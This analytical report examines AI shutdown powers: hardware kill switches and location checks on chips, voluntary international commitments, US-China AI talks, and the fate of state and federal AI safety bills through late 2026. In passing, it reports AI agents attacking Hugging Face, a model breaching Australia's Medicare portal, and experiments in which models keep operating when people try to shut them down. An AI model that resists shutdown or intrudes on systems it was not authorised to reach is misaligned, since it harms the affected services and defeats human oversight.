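A chip that fails the check keeps working, but the failure gives the exporter or the Commerce Department a reason to investigate, and they can refuse that customer any more chips. A remote kill switch needs an added mechanism in the chip or its software that stops the chip when it receives a signed command or when its permission expires. Engineers could combine the two by making a chip stop after a failed check, as Foster first proposed, so a Chinese buyer has some reason to see the check as a first step toward a kill switch.

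A stolen key could also do more damage with a kill switch than with location verification. A smuggler who extracts one chip's key can make that chip appear to be in Singapore, but a hacker who obtains the master key for a kill switch could stop every chip it controls, including those running hospital systems in countries that have never broken an export rule.

Unlike every other shutdown mechanism, a hardware switch could stop a published model that the developer can no longer reach. But it would work only on chips that had it, and the people most determined to keep a model running would look for older chips. Other governments would also have to trust whoever held the key, and after the H20 affair China is unlikely to trust Washington with it.

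### What the international commitments require

If no single country can stop the whole system, governments and companies have to co-ordinate. They tried several times between 2024 and 2026, but none of these efforts gives anyone the power to shut anything down.

| Commitment | Does it bind? | What would trigger a halt? | How could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | No | A risk above the company's own threshold that it cannot reduce | Mainly from what the company publishes |
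| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | No, it is a request | Nothing | It contains no promise to check |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | The governments have announced no legal duty | Nothing; a serious incident should lead to a warning | No published method |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The governments have announced no legal duty | Nothing; a person must be involved in major military action | No published method |

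### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to safety commitments. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, presented the commitments as protection against a *Terminator*-style disaster, and SecurityWeek wrote that in extreme cases companies "will have to hit the kill switch".

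*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, asks each company to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, but it does not mention a kill switch or require a company to be able to stop a running model. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. This promise is mainly about building and releasing models. It arguably also covers withdrawing them, since keeping a model in service could count as deploying it, but the text doesn't specify this.

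The commitments are voluntary, and the company itself sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. It may take advice from its home government, defined as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which may also receive details too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI, that is the US government. The commitments would not have given Australia any right to information about the model that entered its Medicare portal.

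Outsiders can check whether the companies published their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as they had promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not, including all three Chinese ones. Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. It found the wording so vague that readers could not easily tell whether a company had kept its promises.

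An independent reviewer with access to internal records could do better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends such reviews and names two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, that had committed to commissioning them. A reviewer could find that a company had ignored its own threshold, but would find nothing wrong if the company had followed a threshold that was set too high.

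### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They worry that AI systems may soon do most of the research needed to build better ones, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

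*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. That vagueness probably helped attract signatures from people at competing companies, but it also means nobody can break the letter's terms.

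The world lacks the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. If two countries agreed to limit training, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other was using and what for. Location checks could supply a small part of that information, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI said the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future", while Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company said what development would cause it to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested in his comment on the letter that companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for Washington. They could do this now, and a working design would be much better evidence of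 their intentions than a signature.

### The US-China incident channel

Two months later the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The difference would matter if either side later claimed that the channel covered only systems beyond human ability.

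Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have counted as an incident under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's.

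Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since officials can't warn other governments about incidents they don't know of. China's Cybersecurity Law already places such a duty on network operators, while American rules have more gaps.

A binding version could look like the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Five months later governments adopted the convention, which obliges a country to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that could affect them. It gives neighbours time to protect themselves, which Australia lacked in June, but it does not let anyone shut down a foreign reactor. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not give third countries that time.

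Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US-China AI dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press accounts of that meeting do not mention a formal session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel.

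Bessent announced a different result. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the more general Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control, but the quoted words do not mention military decisions.

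Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and armies are unlikely to let a rival inspect the software that runs their weapons. The understanding, as Bessent describes it, also mainly covers who starts an operation. An officer could satisfy it by approving the launch of a drone swarm, even if nobody could call the drones back.

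## How attitudes affect the chances of safety laws

No international agreement yet lets anyone stop an AI system, so an enforceable shutdown rule has to come from a national or state legislature. Presidents, governors and ministers seem to strongly influence whether legislatures act, but party control, lobbying, public opinion and accidents could explain the same outcomes. Utah is a good first case for separating these causes because in 2026 a Republican president opposed an AI safety bill that a Republican had introduced in the state's Republican-controlled legislature.

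### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once managed sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. As Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes it, the bill resembled California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. The bill did not require a stop control or let officials order a shutdown, so it was far milder than H.R. 9917, the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

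On 27 January a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved the bill by eight votes to none, with two members absent. Broadband Breakfast says it then died in the state Senate, but it never got that far. The dated records give this sequence:

- **5 February:** The House "circled" the bill, which means postponing it without a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).
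- **12 February:** White House officials sent a one-sentence memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda".
- **3 March:** The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, according to the advocacy group Better Utah.
- **6 March:** The House filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

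The House postponed the bill a week before the memo, so the memo can't explain the delay, although UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the two events in the opposite order. Private pressure might explain it. On 15 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had urged Fiefia in several conversations over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward, and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Some of those conversations may have happened before the postponement on 5 February, but legislatures also postpone bills for ordinary reasons.

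The memo probably mattered more in the weeks that followed. The House could have returned to the bill at any time during the session but did not. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, as saying the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

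Utah's legislators were willing to regulate AI in other ways. Eight days after the memo, the House passed HB 438, a bill on companion chatbots, with 68 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) shows that the governor signed HB 276, another Republican AI bill, in March. White House opposition is therefore the most likely reason that HB 286 never got a floor vote. The bill might still have failed without that opposition, since only one committee had voted on it.

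In June, after defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result may have had little to do with AI, but it should reassure Republicans who fear losing their seats over a safety bill.

### How the White House influences state laws

Presidents who want to influence state AI laws depend on state legislators, especially the leaders who control the agenda. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the bill failed because House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up. Perez told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

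Tennessee offers clearer evidence of pressure than Utah, because the bill's sponsor described it in public. Republican State Senator Ken Yager had proposed safety and transparency duties for AI companies. On 7 April he told a committee that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. The new version covered only chatbots. In Nebraska, another Republican's bill shrank in the same way after White House officials contacted lawmakers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers had written to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing states to abandon such bills.

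Governors can veto safety bills, and the threat of a veto can be enough to get a bill changed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, obtained large changes to the RAISE Act when she signed it.

Voluntary deals give legislators a reason to wait. A senator who doubts the need for a law can point to the White House Accord and ask to see how it works first. But the companies that signed the accord accepted that its measures could later become law, so it might help Congress agree on the text of a bill.

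Preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, reaches furthest because it can cancel laws that states have already passed. The administration has tried several times to get Congress to enact it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported.

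Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" laws from leftover federal broadband money, which totaled roughly $21 billion nationwide. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal rules. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, and his group says the same of the commission (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

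He is probably right about the law, but a legal threat can work before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judgment, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Because both the government and a company sued, it is hard to tell which had more influence.

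### Four proposals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act has been in the House Homeland Security Committee since July. According to Broadband Breakfast, its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the period between an election and the start of the new Congress. Republican leaders control both chambers until then. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, WLRN reported.

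The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress adjourns during that time, he can also block the bill by doing nothing, and Congress cannot override him. Lieu's bill would have to reach Trump by about 22 December to avoid this. The bill is very unlikely to pass that quickly, but Lieu can introduce it again in January, when he will be part of the House leadership.

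The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has better prospects. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with two more members from each party, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require frontier developers to report incidents, and the largest to submit to assessments by independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order before any incident. The order would cover a model's development and deployment, as well as its use inside the company, which H.R. 9917 largely leaves out.

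According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December. Much of the disagreement is about preemption. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, Section 9(b) would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Shutdown is not among the requirements listed for Section 9(b), so California could arguably still adopt the emergency power that Newsom wants. His panel's plan for independent tests of shutdown procedures would be more vulnerable to preemption, because a court might count the tests as audits.

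On 19 November Trahan proposed making the clause a floor, so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, Lau and colleagues report. A floor would make the bill easier for many Democrats to support, but it would weaken the bargain that might win over the White House and industry, which want one national rule in exchange for accepting new federal duties. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not".

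Preemption divides Republicans too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who opposed a three-year freeze on state laws in an earlier draft. He would let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud.

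Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these details from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The senators had not published any text by mid-September. As described, the bill would let the government block a model's release but not shut a model down, so it would not have stopped the unreleased prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face.

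A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Without an exception for repairs, the pause could stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault.

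According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. The shutdown experiments could become evidence that a model is illegal, depending on how that criterion combines with the others. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

### What the midterm elections change

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democratic leaders will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a Republican speaker will no longer be able to keep Lieu's bill off the floor.

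A Senate minority can still block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. H.R. 9917 began with one Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 shows that Republicans will defy the administration over AI, but they did so to preserve the states' existing powers, and it would be harder to win their votes for a new Homeland Security power.

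Trump's general attitude makes a veto likely. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". But he could sign a narrow bill if it gave him something he wanted, such as preemption. His Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend a federal role in AI regulation around the start of February, and a proposal from his own advisers would be much easier for him to accept. Congress could also add a shutdown clause to a bill he would be reluctant to veto. Lawmakers are trying this with chip export limits, which they want to add to the annual defence bill.

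Democrats have not settled on a plan. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority, according to Lau and colleagues. CityNews reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on preemption either. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House. But his agenda, as Crowell & Moring describes it, emphasises transparency, independently verified standards and fines, and does not mention a duty to keep an off switch.

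State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Those states are less likely than Utah was to yield to a Republican White House, though Congress could preempt their laws first.

### What people told pollsters

Supporters of AI safety laws often cite polls, but most of the poll questions were not about shutting AI down. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". Someone who sees that risk could still not trust a cabinet secretary with the power to stop a model.

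| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | US adults | Whether AI might "someday destroy humanity" | 60% saw at least a moderate risk |
| The same poll | US adults | Pausing AI development | 50% in favour |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Americans | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| Midterm exit poll, November 2026 | Voters | Influence of AI and data centres on their vote for Congress | 56% said "crucial or major factor" |
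| AI Policy Institute, cited by Lieu in July 2026 | US voters | Requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability | 86% in favour |

Only the last result concerns a shutdown law, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. A fairer survey on H.R. 9917 would have separate questions on the duty on companies and the order from officials, and would mention the drawbacks, such as hospitals losing a service they use.

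The exit poll is especially hard to interpret because it combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed local measures restricting data centres. Crowell & Moring reports that more than 40 passed, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 33 out of 45. The main complaints about data centres were electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

No survey appears to have asked people in several countries the same question about shutdown powers or a pause. Without one, nobody can say whether public opinion explains why the European Union adopted a stop duty and Britain refused a shutdown power.

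### Party, lobbying, opinion and accidents

The table compares proposals from earlier sections with those in this one.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Government's position | Result by early December 2026 | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Governor opposed | Vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports |
| Montana's shutdown duty | Daniel Zolnikov, Republican | Unclear | Removed at the sponsor's request | A risk management policy |
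| New York RAISE Act | Andrew Gounardes, Democrat | Governor wanted changes | Enacted without its ban on dangerous releases | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia, Republican | White House opposed | No floor vote | HB 276, a different AI law |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Ken Yager, Republican | White House sought changes | Narrowed | Chatbot rules in the amended bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | European Commission | In favour, then sought a delay | Enacted, then postponed | None |
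| British NC12 | Alex Sobel, Labour | Government refused | Not adopted | A proposed clause on gathering information about AI incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican | President opposes limits on AI | In committee | The voluntary White House Accord |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat | Wants preemption; view of the bill unclear | In committee | None yet |
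| Sanders-Casar bill | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | President opposes limits on AI | In committee | None yet |

No proposal in the table became law intact when the executive opposed it. This is partly due to how the institutions work. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so its attitude usually decides which amendments pass, whatever the subject. American cases are more informative because the president and governors have to persuade legislatures they do not control.

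**Party control** only partly explains what happens to AI bills. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, and Virginia's Democratic majority tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, according to Pluribus News. In Utah and Tennessee, Republicans wrote the bills that the Republican White House opposed. Party does seem to affect whom the White House can influence. Its pressure worked on Republican legislators, but New York's Democratic governor completed the RAISE Act in March despite Trump's order against state laws.

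Lobbying also has a mixed record. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, lobbyists often succeed by changing an official's mind, so lobbying and the official's attitude can both explain the same decision. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions, but a president who already sees AI as a source of growth will find it persuasive.

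HB 286 failed even though its sponsor claimed, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, that 90% of Utah voters supported it. Public opinion may have more effect when legislators lose their seats because of it. This may have happened in the midterms, but the new Congress has not yet met.

**Accidents** have changed the agenda more than the law. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress from both parties announced new bills, and Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown duty in 2024, came to support an emergency power. His case suggests that accidents can improve a law's chances by changing an executive's attitude. But the British government refused a kill switch two months after the attack, and by early December, five months after it, no national or state legislature had passed a shutdown law in response. That is a short time to write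 a law, so the lack of one doesn't show that accidents have no effect.

### Whether reporting duties pass more easily

Reporting duties should be easier to pass than shutdown powers because they cost companies less and don't let officials take a chatbot offline. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

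The American state bills are weak evidence for this. Of the six bills mainly about transparency and reporting, three became law, in California, New York and Illinois. The other three, in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, stalled or lost their frontier provisions. Two bills contained a shutdown duty, SB 1047 and the first version of Montana's act, and neither became law with that duty.

Chance could easily produce this difference. If three of the eight bills succeeded at random, both shutdown bills would fail 36% of the time. The two failures are also poor evidence about shutdown itself, because Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty when he vetoed SB 1047, and Zolnikov removed the duty from his own bill. The European Union enacted a stop duty, though it later delayed it.

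Audits may be among the harder measures to pass. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its audits but without its emergency order, that would be better evidence that legislators object specifically to shutdown powers.

Fiefia's next bill will test how much the White House influences Utah legislators. He will be in the state Senate after winning his primary by a large margin, but many of the same colleagues will vote on the bill. If they pass a similar bill while the administration still objects, the president's attitude matters less than it appeared to in 2026. If the bill passes after the White House drops its objection, the evidence for its influence will be stronger, although the incidents since February might also have changed legislators' minds.
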